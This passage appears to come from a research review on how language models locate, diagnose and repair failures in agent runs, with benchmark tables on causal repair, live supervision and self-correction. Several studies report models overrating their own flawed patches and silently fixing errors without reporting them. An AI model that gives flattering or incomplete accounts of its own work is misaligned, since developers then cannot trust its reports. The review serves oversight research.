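One of the failed runs shows how the scoring works. An agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued several refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The only error the checker reported was that the email was missing or incomplete.

| Correction | Models | Successes after correction | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
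|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed the last correction. The checker had found no fault with the refunds, so the €2.66 payment was right, and the model replaced it with a wrong one that the agent could not take back.

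The placebo at step 42 repeats the original refund, which puts the agent exactly where it stood before it wrote the faulty email. From there it succeeded three times out of five, so it could often write an adequate email on a second try. The placebo at step 43 makes the agent send the faulty email first, and it then recovered only once in five. Roughly half of the 80 points for correcting step 43 may therefore come from not repeating the faulty email, and half from the better email. Five continuations are too few to measure the split precisely, but causal repair clearly includes some of the benefit of a second try at the faulty step.

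When the program repeated the agent's action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed in 27.7% of continuations. This placebo succeeds much less often at the steps that models choose, presumably because it often repeats the mistake. The benchmark therefore gives a model credit for identifying which action not to repeat, even if its replacement is no better than what the agent would have tried next.

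### Results for thirteen models

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures averaging 66 steps. They kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from on its own. The last column shows how often each model chose the step that the other models chose most often.

| Model | Causal repair | Success after correction | Chose the majority's step |
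|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 55.8% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 53.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | 52.3% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 53.5% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 50.6% | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | 49.0% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | 45.5% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 49.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | 53.2% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | 46.8% | 56% |
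| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | 48.7% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 47.7% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 34.5% | 68% |

Every model did clearly better than the placebo, so all of them can often find a point at which one action rescues a run. The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would move it from last place to fourth.

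Individual diagnoses are less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna reviewed all 62 failures a second time, its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but it chose a different step in 26% of cases, and its score on each failure changed by an average of 21 points. A developer who asks for one diagnosis of one run should expect similar variation.

If the researchers had scored models by agreement with the majority's step, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. The two rankings of the 13 models correlate at 0.43. Canale and Soulis conclude that a model's agreement with the others about the faulty step does not measure its ability to rescue the run. Agreement and rescue ability differ by definition, but the correlation is weak evidence of how much they differ. The repair scores are noisy (rankings from two random halves of the failures correlate at only 0.47 on average),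 which would lower the correlation even if the two abilities were closely linked. Within the benchmark, corrections at the majority's step also did better than corrections at other steps, at +48.1 against +30.5.

They also tested the last-step shortcut by forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the final step of every run, and its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Position alone is therefore a poor guide here. However, this test is more lenient than Naagarajan and Streif's, because the model still read the run and chose the action. Canale and Soulis also describe the figure of 67% to 96% as a finding about existing benchmarks in general, but it covers three sets of runs from one benchmark.

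### With and without knowing that the run failed

The input to the main test states that the run failed, so the test does not measure detection. A second test leaves that statement out. A supervisor follows the recorded run as it unfolds, and before each action that cannot be undone, such as a refund or an email, it must either let the agent proceed or replace the action. It can intervene only once. The 62 failed runs are mixed with 25 successful ones, and the supervisor does not know which are which.

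Four models took both tests on the same failures:

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference | 95% interval | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
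| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol scored clearly worse. The intervals for the other three are too wide to rule out a loss of several points.

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run and in only three successful ones, so a failure to notice problems does not explain its loss. In 81% of the failing runs it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act early. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it named when it reviewed the finished run. In the refund run, this would be like making the agent open the 2026 policy and then leaving it to work out the refund. The agent might use the new policy or go back to the old one.

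The high rates of intervention are not comparable with the poor detection scores in Advani's study because the tasks differ. These supervisors are newer, the relevant policies and orders are often in the record, and a supervisor gets about 17 chances to object in an average run. An intervention in a failing run also doesn't prove that the supervisor had found the mistake that would make it fail. Supervisors could have used the agent's identity as a shortcut, because 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger model that produced none of the failures. Canale and Soulis found no sign that they did. Supervisors intervened in 8% of cases on successful runs by the weaker agents, compared with 18% for the stronger one.

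The two tests differ in more than the oracle input. The reviewer of a finished run sees what followed the mistake, which can expose it, and can change any step. The live supervisor sees only the run so far and can act only before an irreversible action. It is also warned that needless interventions count against it, and its first objection is final. The limited choice of steps probably did not cause GPT-6.1 Sol's loss, because 90% of its after-the-fact corrections were at steps where a live supervisor could also have acted, and those corrections scored +48.2. The other differences could still have contributed. Telling live supervisors that every run will fail would isolate the effect of the oracle input.

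False alarms were nearly harmless in OpsWorld because the supervisor usually sent a suitable refund or email itself, and the agent then finished the job. In other settings, intervening can do more harm than good. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, a 2026 study of question-answering agents, reports a comparison in which interventions rescued seven runs that would have failed but caused 11 to fail that would have succeeded.

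### Does a failure have one decisive step?

Many failures have no decisive step in the sense of a point of no return. Examples are the omissions that Naagarajan and Streif found and the failures in Traverse that build up over several weak decisions. Failures without a decisive step can still be easy to repair. In ReplayRCA, models chose the final step of a run 117 times, typically because one action was missing at the end, and the agent then succeeded in 90% of continuations.

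How common decisive steps are also depends on the agent, the task and the definition. On the same airline tasks, Naagarajan and Streif confirmed a decisive step in 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures and in none of a Mistral agent's 30 failures. On the telecoms tasks of tau2-bench, the share was 87% for GPT-4.1. For a coding agent, it was 8% when the criterion was whether the reference repair could still make the code pass, and 52% when it was whether the repair could still be applied as a patch.

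In other failures, several steps matter. In the refund run, correcting step 3, 6 or 7 would each be enough. If the agent had also emailed the wrong customer, no single correction would be enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 24 small constructed cases to distinguish these situations, with two agents passing numbers to a third. In eight cases, both messages were corrupted and both had to be repaired. Replaying with one message repaired at a time found none of these repairs, and neither did a model that only read the log. Testing pairs as well found all eight. These eight cases were designed to need two repairs, so they don't show how often natural failures do. ReplayRCA provides limited evidence on that question. On the 13 failures where the checker found three or more kinds of fault, the average causal repair was only +13.4, and five of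 the 62 failures were never repaired by any model.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by dividing responsibility among interacting steps, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does so by treating disagreement between annotators as information about the failure. Both approaches seem to reflect how these runs fail better than a single label does.

Even when one step stands out as the best to repair, it may do so only for a particular agent. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed ALFWorld runs by a 7-billion-parameter model and tried many single-step repairs, with different models finishing the run. In one case, the best repair for the 7B model was going to the fridge at step 0. This did not help a 14B model, which already succeeded from that point; the same action helped it most at step 20. Among failures chosen because some repair helped,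 the two models agreed on the best place to intervene in only 32% of runs, while two halves of the 7B model's own attempts agreed in 62%. In a separate set of 60 failures, choosing repairs by how well they worked for the 14B model lowered the 7B model's success rate by 25 percentage points, compared with choosing by the 7B model's own attempts.

### What a successful repair leaves open

A repair can therefore be right for one agent and still be weak evidence of what originally caused the failure. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this. In their example, which is close to the refund run, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, and a correction at either step counts. The model also writes a short diagnosis, but only its chosen step and action affect the score, so a wrong explanation does not lower the score if the action works.

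A model can repair some failures without having the right answer. In 17 of the 62 failures, the agent never opened an image attached to its task. These were easier to repair than the failures where it had looked at the images, because the correction was often just to open one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cannot see images, scored +42.4 on the tasks with images, about the same as on the others. It could detect that the agent had skipped an image without seeing what the image contained.

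*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the explanation itself. The system turns the explanation into a prediction, builds at least three new tasks with the same suspected trigger, and runs the same agent on them. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of those tasks, the system treats it as a habit of the agent. For the refund run, the new tasks might contain other documents marked as superseded. If the agent heeded those labels, ignoring them would be a poor explanation of its general behaviour, even though opening the 2026 policy would have corrected the original run. A language model decides whether the same error has recurred, so this method needs a judge, which ReplayRCA does not.

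ReplayRCA's results also come from a single simulated workplace. All 62 failures came from two of its three kinds of task, and 41 came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents were all small models running without extended reasoning, while most of the reviewers were larger and all of them reasoned before answering. Canale and Soulis tried to add failures by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts it failed repeatedly on only three tasks, and in all three it usually recovered when they replayed its own action, so none could serve as a test.

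## Judging one's own work and judging another's

BenchTrace, Traverse and ReplayRCA all ask a model to review a run as an outsider. An agent that reflects on its failures has to review its own work, and it may be worse at that. BenchTrace leaves this question open. In it, Huang, Cheng and colleagues tell the reviewer that it is evaluating "a language model agent", even if the reviewer produced the run. Their data record which model produced each run, but they do not report scores separately for each of those models.

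Even if results were split by author, they would be hard to interpret, because some models make more obvious mistakes than others. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check mathematical solutions written by all three. Each model caught errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. If Claude did well at checking its own work, that might be because its errors are easy to see. Several experiments avoid this problem by keeping the mistake the same and changing only whose it appears to be.

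### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3", as if the model had written it. The model could continue, but it stops there without correcting the error. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model replies that the answer is 2.

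The benchmark has 2,047 errors. Of these, 286 are slips on trivial questions, 1,313 are planted in solutions to school mathematics problems, and 448 are genuine errors from solutions that language models wrote. Tsui measures the gap between the two placements as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model's accuracy is 80% when the error is the user's and 20% when the error appears to be its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot is 0 for a model that does equally well in both cases, and it is defined as 0 for a model that never corrects the user's errors. Because the measure is a ratio, accuracies of 8% and 2% would also give 75%.

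The average blind spot of 14 open models that do not reason at length was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the solution, so the models must have been able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected. The table shows accuracy when the error was in the model's own output.

| Model | No prompt | After "Wait" | Reasoning version of the model |
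|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure does not apply to the leading models of 2026. Every test item also contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. That risk is real, since GPT-4 lost accuracy in 2023 when Huang, Chen and colleagues had it review answers that were mostly right.

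The models had not made the errors in the main test themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that models could have caught. The result also suggests that changing the apparent author helps much less with natural errors than the 64.5% implies. In most of these cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge to spot the mistake.

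### Asking for a check

Tsui's two versions differ both in the apparent author of the error and in whether the model has to write a new reply. It has to write one when the error is in the user's message, which gives it an occasion to object, but it can just stop when the error is in its own output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) remove this second difference by asking the model to check every time.

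In one condition, the model had to audit its own reasoning, which contained a planted wrong claim such as 5 × 16 = 96, and name any wrong result. The other conditions used the same instruction but first repeated the claim, character for character, in a user message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. The table gives the share of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly rejected the claim.

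| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

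At least one label helped significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and in those 10 the best label helped by 23 to 93 percentage points. The baselines are low partly because Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which the model had already let the error pass without an audit.

Repeating a claim also tells the model which claim to check, which could explain the gain. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 72B. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, while labelling the copy as memory had an effect of 46.7 points. When the prompt warned only that intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, the model rejected the planted claim in none of the 30 tasks.

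The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and the labels made little difference to final answers. The experiment therefore measures whether a model reports an error more than whether it can reach the right answer despite one. If an agent corrects a mistaken refund without reporting the mistake, the customer is no worse off, but a developer who relies on the agent's account of its work won't learn that anything went wrong.

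### Rating a patch just after writing it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge work they had actually produced. About ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote patches for software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave these ratings in three settings: in a fresh context, where the patch appeared in a user's message; in a later turn of a conversation where the patch appeared as the model's own output; and in the same reply as the patch. The software projects' tests determined which patches were correct.

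The clearest figures come from GPT-5 rating its own patches. In a fresh context, its ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The chance that an incorrect patch outranked a correct one therefore rose from about 1% to between 8% and 11%. GPT-5 gave all its patches higher ratings than it had in a fresh context, but the increase was largest for the incorrect ones.

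Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own earlier output. The format alone was therefore not enough to distort the ratings, and the model also had to have written the patches. This comparison changes which model does the rating as well as whether it wrote the patches, but across the models that Khullar and colleagues paired with one another, the bias was again largest when a model rated its own patches.

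Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its ratings of security risk. In a fresh context, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Because the models rated risk, this is indirect evidence about judgments of correctness.

The figure of 0.99 is unlikely to hold elsewhere. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of harder software repairs, the same-model reviewers also started with a fresh context but did little better than chance. A fresh context removes only one source of error, which is not enough to make a model a good judge of its own work.

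### Do agents notice their mistakes while they work?

Rating a finished patch is simpler than noticing a mistake in the middle of a long task. Rahman and colleagues studied whether agents notice their own mistakes, using the labelled first mistakes in the Traverse collection. Two language models read what each agent wrote after its first mistake and recorded whether it ever acknowledged having gone wrong and, if so, whether it had worked this out for itself or was reacting to an error message.

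The agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of runs, and they caught it without an error message in only about one in seven. If both figures cover the same runs, the agents needed an error message to catch it in nearly half. In the refund run, every tool call succeeded, so the agent would have seen no error message. To catch the mistake, it would have had to look again at the word "superseded".

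Agents did not recover more often where they noticed more of their mistakes. In software repair, their reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because in software repair a failing test exposes an error and a passing test confirms the fix. This is plausible, but an agent that responds to a failing test would often mention it in its reasoning, and that reasoning usually overlooked the mistake. Some of the mistakes in software runs may instead have been harmless, since annotators marked mistakes almost as often in solved runs as in failed ones.

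Rahman and colleagues call the results on noticing and recovery directional because they rest on smaller samples. The reported rate of unnoticed mistakes may also be an overestimate, since an agent that changed course without comment would count as not having noticed. The models in Chen and colleagues' study often changed course in this way.

Most of the outside judges on Traverse reported a mistake in well over half of the software runs that had one. This doesn't show that they notice more than the agents themselves, because the judges knew they were looking for mistakes, could see the whole run and often raised false alarms. A fair comparison would interrupt the agent and ask it the same question about the same steps.

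### Why the place of an error matters

Tsui attributes this blind spot to how rarely models see corrections in training. In five ordinary sets of training conversations, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets made from the output of reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The test was mathematical but more than 98% of the examples were not, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking rather than new knowledge.

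The trained model had a smaller blind spot but still left most errors uncorrected on the hardest set of problems, fixing only 23.2% of errors in its own output and 29.5% of the user's. A lack of corrections in training also doesn't easily explain the results for GPT-5, a reasoning model that still overrated its wrong patches.

Those results fit better with commitment, the tendency to stand by something one has already done. Khullar and colleagues take the idea from human psychology and do not establish what causes it in language models. Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that training teaches models to respond to claims from users and tools but not to pick out and reject their own earlier statements. Their planted claims show that a model can treat a statement as settled even if it didn't write it.

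A third possibility is that a model finds its own phrasing more plausible than other text. This familiarity alone can't explain the drop in GPT-5's ratings, because the patches were just as familiar in a fresh context, where GPT-5 judged them almost perfectly. But familiarity may strengthen the effect of commitment, which would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 did not defend GPT-5's patches when they appeared in its own turn.

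There is some direct evidence that where an error appears affects how a model processes it internally. Tsui compared the internal activations of two small models when the same error was in the user's message and when it was in their own output. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own output. Adding "Wait" also led to more corrections but hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

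### Reviewing in a fresh context

To counter the bias, Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the work into a new conversation and asking for a review there. A follow-up question in the old conversation is simpler and can be cheaper, because the system can reuse computation. They also warn against testing a reviewer only on other models' work, since such a test would miss the bias.

The benefit is less certain outside their experiments. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 code samples, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them under four conditions.

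| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

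A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but the language of the review also differed between those two conditions. A fresh session did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). Song originally reported that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one of the three same-session runs could not be verified. The errors were planted after Claude wrote the work, so the experiment may understate how strongly a model defends its own mistakes.

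A fresh context also doesn't help if the model will misunderstand the task in the same way again. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed programs that language models had written and tested before submission. In 71 cases (28.5%), the test relied on the same error or unchecked assumption as the program. Kimi K3, for example, misread a parameter describing how a metal hardens and used that misreading to calculate its test's expected results. A new session might well read the parameter the same way.

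Models seem more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found this in all six models it tested on questions about medical images. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a reviewer and how convincing each model's errors were, so it avoids the problem in *Hard2Verify*. However, it does not show whether models favour their own answers or lack the knowledge to spot the errors, because a model that mistakes one condition for another when answering will probably make the same mistake when checking.

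If the reviewer lacks the same knowledge as the agent, it needs new evidence as well as a new conversation. *VeriHarness* (2026) suggests ways to provide that evidence without changing the model. The system can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, have the reviewer look up the source of a specific claim, or give the reviewer a list of checks drawn from past failures. For the refund run, a useful check might be "confirm that the policy is current before paying". That would lead a reviewer back to the file list even if it had first found the 2024 policy convincing.

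### Locating and diagnosing one's own failures

These experiments mostly test detection and correction. Tsui scores the final answer, Khullar and colleagues collect one rating per patch, and Chen and colleagues point the model to the faulty claim. Song's scoring comes closer to localisation because it matches findings to planted errors partly by position, but those errors were in finished documents and programs, not in agent runs. Li and Samanta and colleagues asked models to locate their own reasoning errors, but did not compare this with how well the same models locate identical errors made by others.

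In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents working for different companies along a chain had to trace a defect to its source. In chains of three companies, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the defect came from their own company and 44.3% when it came from another. Claude agents showed a smaller gap, at 42.5% and 59.6%. The effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for how far the agent was from the point where the defect entered, so it is not evidence of a reluctance to accept blame. Even with only one company in the chain, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the defect entered.

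Some evidence suggests that a model's role changes the kind of cause it names when diagnosing a failure. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for the failures of others. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy in language models. In the refund run, a model in the agent's position might blame a confusing folder, while an observer might blame a careless agent. Both explanations are partly true, so a shift in blame does not show which role gives the better diagnosis.

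BenchTrace's data would allow a better test, in which GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each review runs by both models without being told which model produced them. If both reviewers did worse on GPT-4.1's runs, those failures would be harder to find or explain. The test would show a particular difficulty with one's own failures only if each reviewer did worse on its own runs than the other reviewer's scores would predict. Repeating the test with each run placed in the reviewer's own conversation would then separate the effect of having made the mistake from the effect of where the record appears.

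## Does a correct reflection prevent the next failure?

An agent reflects on a failed run to avoid failing the same way again. *Reflexion* and most later work measured only whether the next attempts scored higher. In BenchTrace's second test, the evolution test, Huang and colleagues choose which failures an agent learns from and then check whether it repeats them.

### Placing an agent just before a similar failure

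Each test case has three stages:

1. The agent receives the record of a past run that contains a certain failure and processes it as if the run were its own. A Reflexion agent writes a reflection, while some other agents store the record to look up later.
2. It may then receive several more runs, none of which contains a failure of the same mode.
3. It takes over a run that the researchers have cut off just before a failure of that mode, and continues alone.

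In the refund example, the agent might first study the record of the underpaid customer, then nine runs about lost parcels. It would then take over a new request just after a search has returned one current policy and one outdated one.

The earlier failure can come from the run the agent takes over, from another run of the same subtask (such as the same text adventure), or from a different subtask in the same environment. When it comes from a different subtask, the lesson must apply to new circumstances. There are 3,564 test cases in all.

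The failure avoidance rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does not repeat the given failure, as judged by simple rules. For a wrong individual action or a malformed command, the agent has avoided the failure if none of its new steps produces an observation that appeared during the original failure. For a failure of strategy, such as a loop, the agent has avoided the failure if no run of consecutive new steps as long as the original failure contains half or more of the original observations.

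These rules can be wrong in both directions. If the agent in the refund example opened the 2024 policy only to compare it with the current one, the rule would record a repeated failure because the agent saw the same text as before. An agent that stopped working altogether would be recorded as avoiding every failure.

To check the rules, a human annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently judged 180 cases. They agreed on 132, and the rules matched their shared verdict in 81.8% of those, with a kappa of 0.538. The published percentages imply that the rules were right on 62 of 70 operation failures (wrong individual actions) and 46 of 62 strategy failures. Accuracy on all 180 would probably be lower, because this excludes the cases where the annotator and Claude disagreed.

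### Agents avoid many failures without a memory

An agent that resumes just before a failure can avoid it by luck. The table therefore compares ReAct, an agent that keeps no memory between runs, with agents that learn from past runs. All the agents used Qwen3-32B.

| Environment | No memory (ReAct) | Reflexion | Best of six memory methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 30.1% | 31.9% | 43.1% |
| ALFWorld | 15.4% | 16.1% | 28.5% |
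| BabyAI | 24.0% | 24.5% | 40.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 51.2% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
| Bundled web shopping | 57.8% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Group travel planning | 33.6% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

Reflexion's average lead over ReAct is only 1.3 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Jericho and ALFWorld, Reflexion did slightly worse than ReAct on both. The last column looks better partly because it shows the highest score any method reached in each environment, and no single method reached all six.

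A method can also complete more tasks while avoiding a given failure less often. On BabyAI, ReMem, which reasons about its stored runs and reorganises them, completed 33.5% of tasks, compared with 4.9% for ReAct. But it avoided the given failure in 14.6% of cases, compared with 24.0% for ReAct.

### Correct reflections and avoidance

Huang and colleagues also compared avoidance with the quality of the reflection on the earlier run, but only for operation failures. Avoidance was 48.5% when the reflection got detection, localisation and diagnosis all right, and 37.3% in all other cases. When they considered only whether the location was right, regardless of the diagnosis, avoidance was lower with a correct location (34.6%) than in the remaining cases (39.6%).

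The counts make it possible to separate the cases with a correct location and a wrong diagnosis. Of 745 cases with the right location, 363 also had the right diagnosis, which leaves 382:

(745 × 0.346 − 363 × 0.485) / 382 ≈ 0.21

| Reflection on the earlier run | Cases | Failure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, but location wrong | 2,557 | about 40% |
| Location right, diagnosis wrong | 382 | about 21% |
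| All three right | 363 | 48.5% |

Agents whose model found the right step but misunderstood it therefore had the lowest rate. We can learn almost nothing from detection here, because the model missed the failure in only about eight cases.

Fully correct reflections were also rare, mostly because the model named the wrong step. But the localisation test is strict for single-step failures, so some of the 2,557 reflections that named the wrong step may have been nearly right and contained a useful lesson. That would help explain why avoidance in that group was only nine points lower than in the fully correct group.

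Huang and colleagues suggest that finding a step without understanding it gives the agent nothing to act on and may mislead it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes one way an agent could be misled. Six small models chose their next action after a tool call or a program had failed. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% before it was tried to 54% once the record contained the action and its error message.

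Most of this effect came from having the text of the failed action in the model's context, regardless of what the message said about it. Replacing the action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, while telling the model not to repeat the action did not help. A reflection that points to the failed action without explaining it might have the same drawback. However, this may not apply to Qwen3-32B, which has almost 20 times as many parameters as Gumaan's largest model (1.7 billion).

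### Why the link may not be causal

BenchTrace's comparison does not show that better reflections caused agents to avoid more failures. Failures that are easy to locate may be hard to avoid. In a text adventure, an agent that tries the wrong key in a locked door makes a mistake that is obvious in the record, but a second agent at the same door may not know what to do either. A poor choice among ten reasonable-looking actions is harder to spot, but a new attempt may avoid it by chance.

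The mix of environments could have a similar effect. Even without a memory, agents avoided 57.8% of failures in web shopping and 15.4% in ALFWorld. If fully correct reflections came disproportionately from web shopping, they would be associated with higher avoidance even if the agents ignored them. The published comparison pools all six environments, so it cannot rule this out, even with a p-value below 0.0001 for fully correct reflections. That p-value may also overstate the evidence if several test cases share the same earlier run.

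A better experiment would give some agents the correct diagnosis and others a plausible wrong one, then have them all continue from the same point. BenchTrace already contains the written diagnoses this experiment would need.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such an experiment. Sentry is a system that watches an agent, diagnoses problems such as loops, and gives advice. At 200 points where it was about to give advice, the researchers let the agent continue once with the advice and once without. The agent got over the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without. Its final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in 101. Since both branches started from the same state, the difficulty of the failure cannot explain the difference. But the experiment compared advice with no advice, so it does not isolate the value of a correct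 diagnosis. Sentry's own model also judged whether the agent had got over the problem, although people agreed with 81.8% of the judgements they checked.

### From a diagnosis to a usable instruction

A correct diagnosis may fail to help because it doesn't tell the agent what to do next. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 257 failed attempts at software repair, office workflows and cloud-service problems. Its system, PROBE, diagnosed each failure and gave the agent a hint before one more attempt at the same task. PROBE's diagnosis matched the cause assigned by two engineers in 168 cases (65.4%), but the agent solved only 56 tasks (21.8%) on the second attempt. At least two thirds of the correctly diagnosed failures therefore remained unsolved. The hints still helped, since agents that received only the evaluator's feedback solved six tasks.

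| Cause of the failure | Cases | Cause correctly named | Solved on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not check the result properly | 83 | 97.6% | 25.3% |
| Mishandled a tool failure | 47 | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| Wrong target or final state | 42 | 83.3% | 14.3% |
| Went wrong when submitting the work | 35 | 34.3% | 42.9% |
| Repeated itself without progress | 26 | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Blocked by the computing environment | 24 | 58.3% | 25.0% |

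The failures that PROBE diagnosed best were not the ones that agents repaired most often. Zhao and colleagues call accurate diagnosis "necessary but not sufficient", but their figures show that it was not always necessary. PROBE correctly identified the cause of 12 submission failures, and the agent solved 15 on the second attempt, so at least three of those attempts succeeded without a correct diagnosis. A hint to check the work again before submitting could help regardless of the original cause.

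The wording of the advice may matter as much as the diagnosis. On the cloud-service problems, PROBE and a system that summarised the agent's record each named the cause in 44.9% of 49 cases, but agents solved 15 cases with PROBE's hints and eight with the summaries. PROBE's hints specify what to revisit, what to do there, how to check the result and when not to proceed. In one case, a service was listening on a different port from the one in its configuration, and the agent submitted its work without testing the connection. The hint could be to compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, repeat the failed registration request, and submit only once that worked. For the refund run, a hint of this kind would go beyond the diagnosis "you used an outdated policy" and instruct the agent to open the 2026 file, work out the refund again, and not pay until it had confirmed that the policy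 was current.

*AgentDebug* (2025) looks for the root-cause error in a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback for another try. The reported relative improvement in task success is 26% across ALFWorld, web shopping and GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. At that rate, a success rate of 50% would become 63%. As with PROBE, the result does not show how much of the gain depended on the diagnosis being right.

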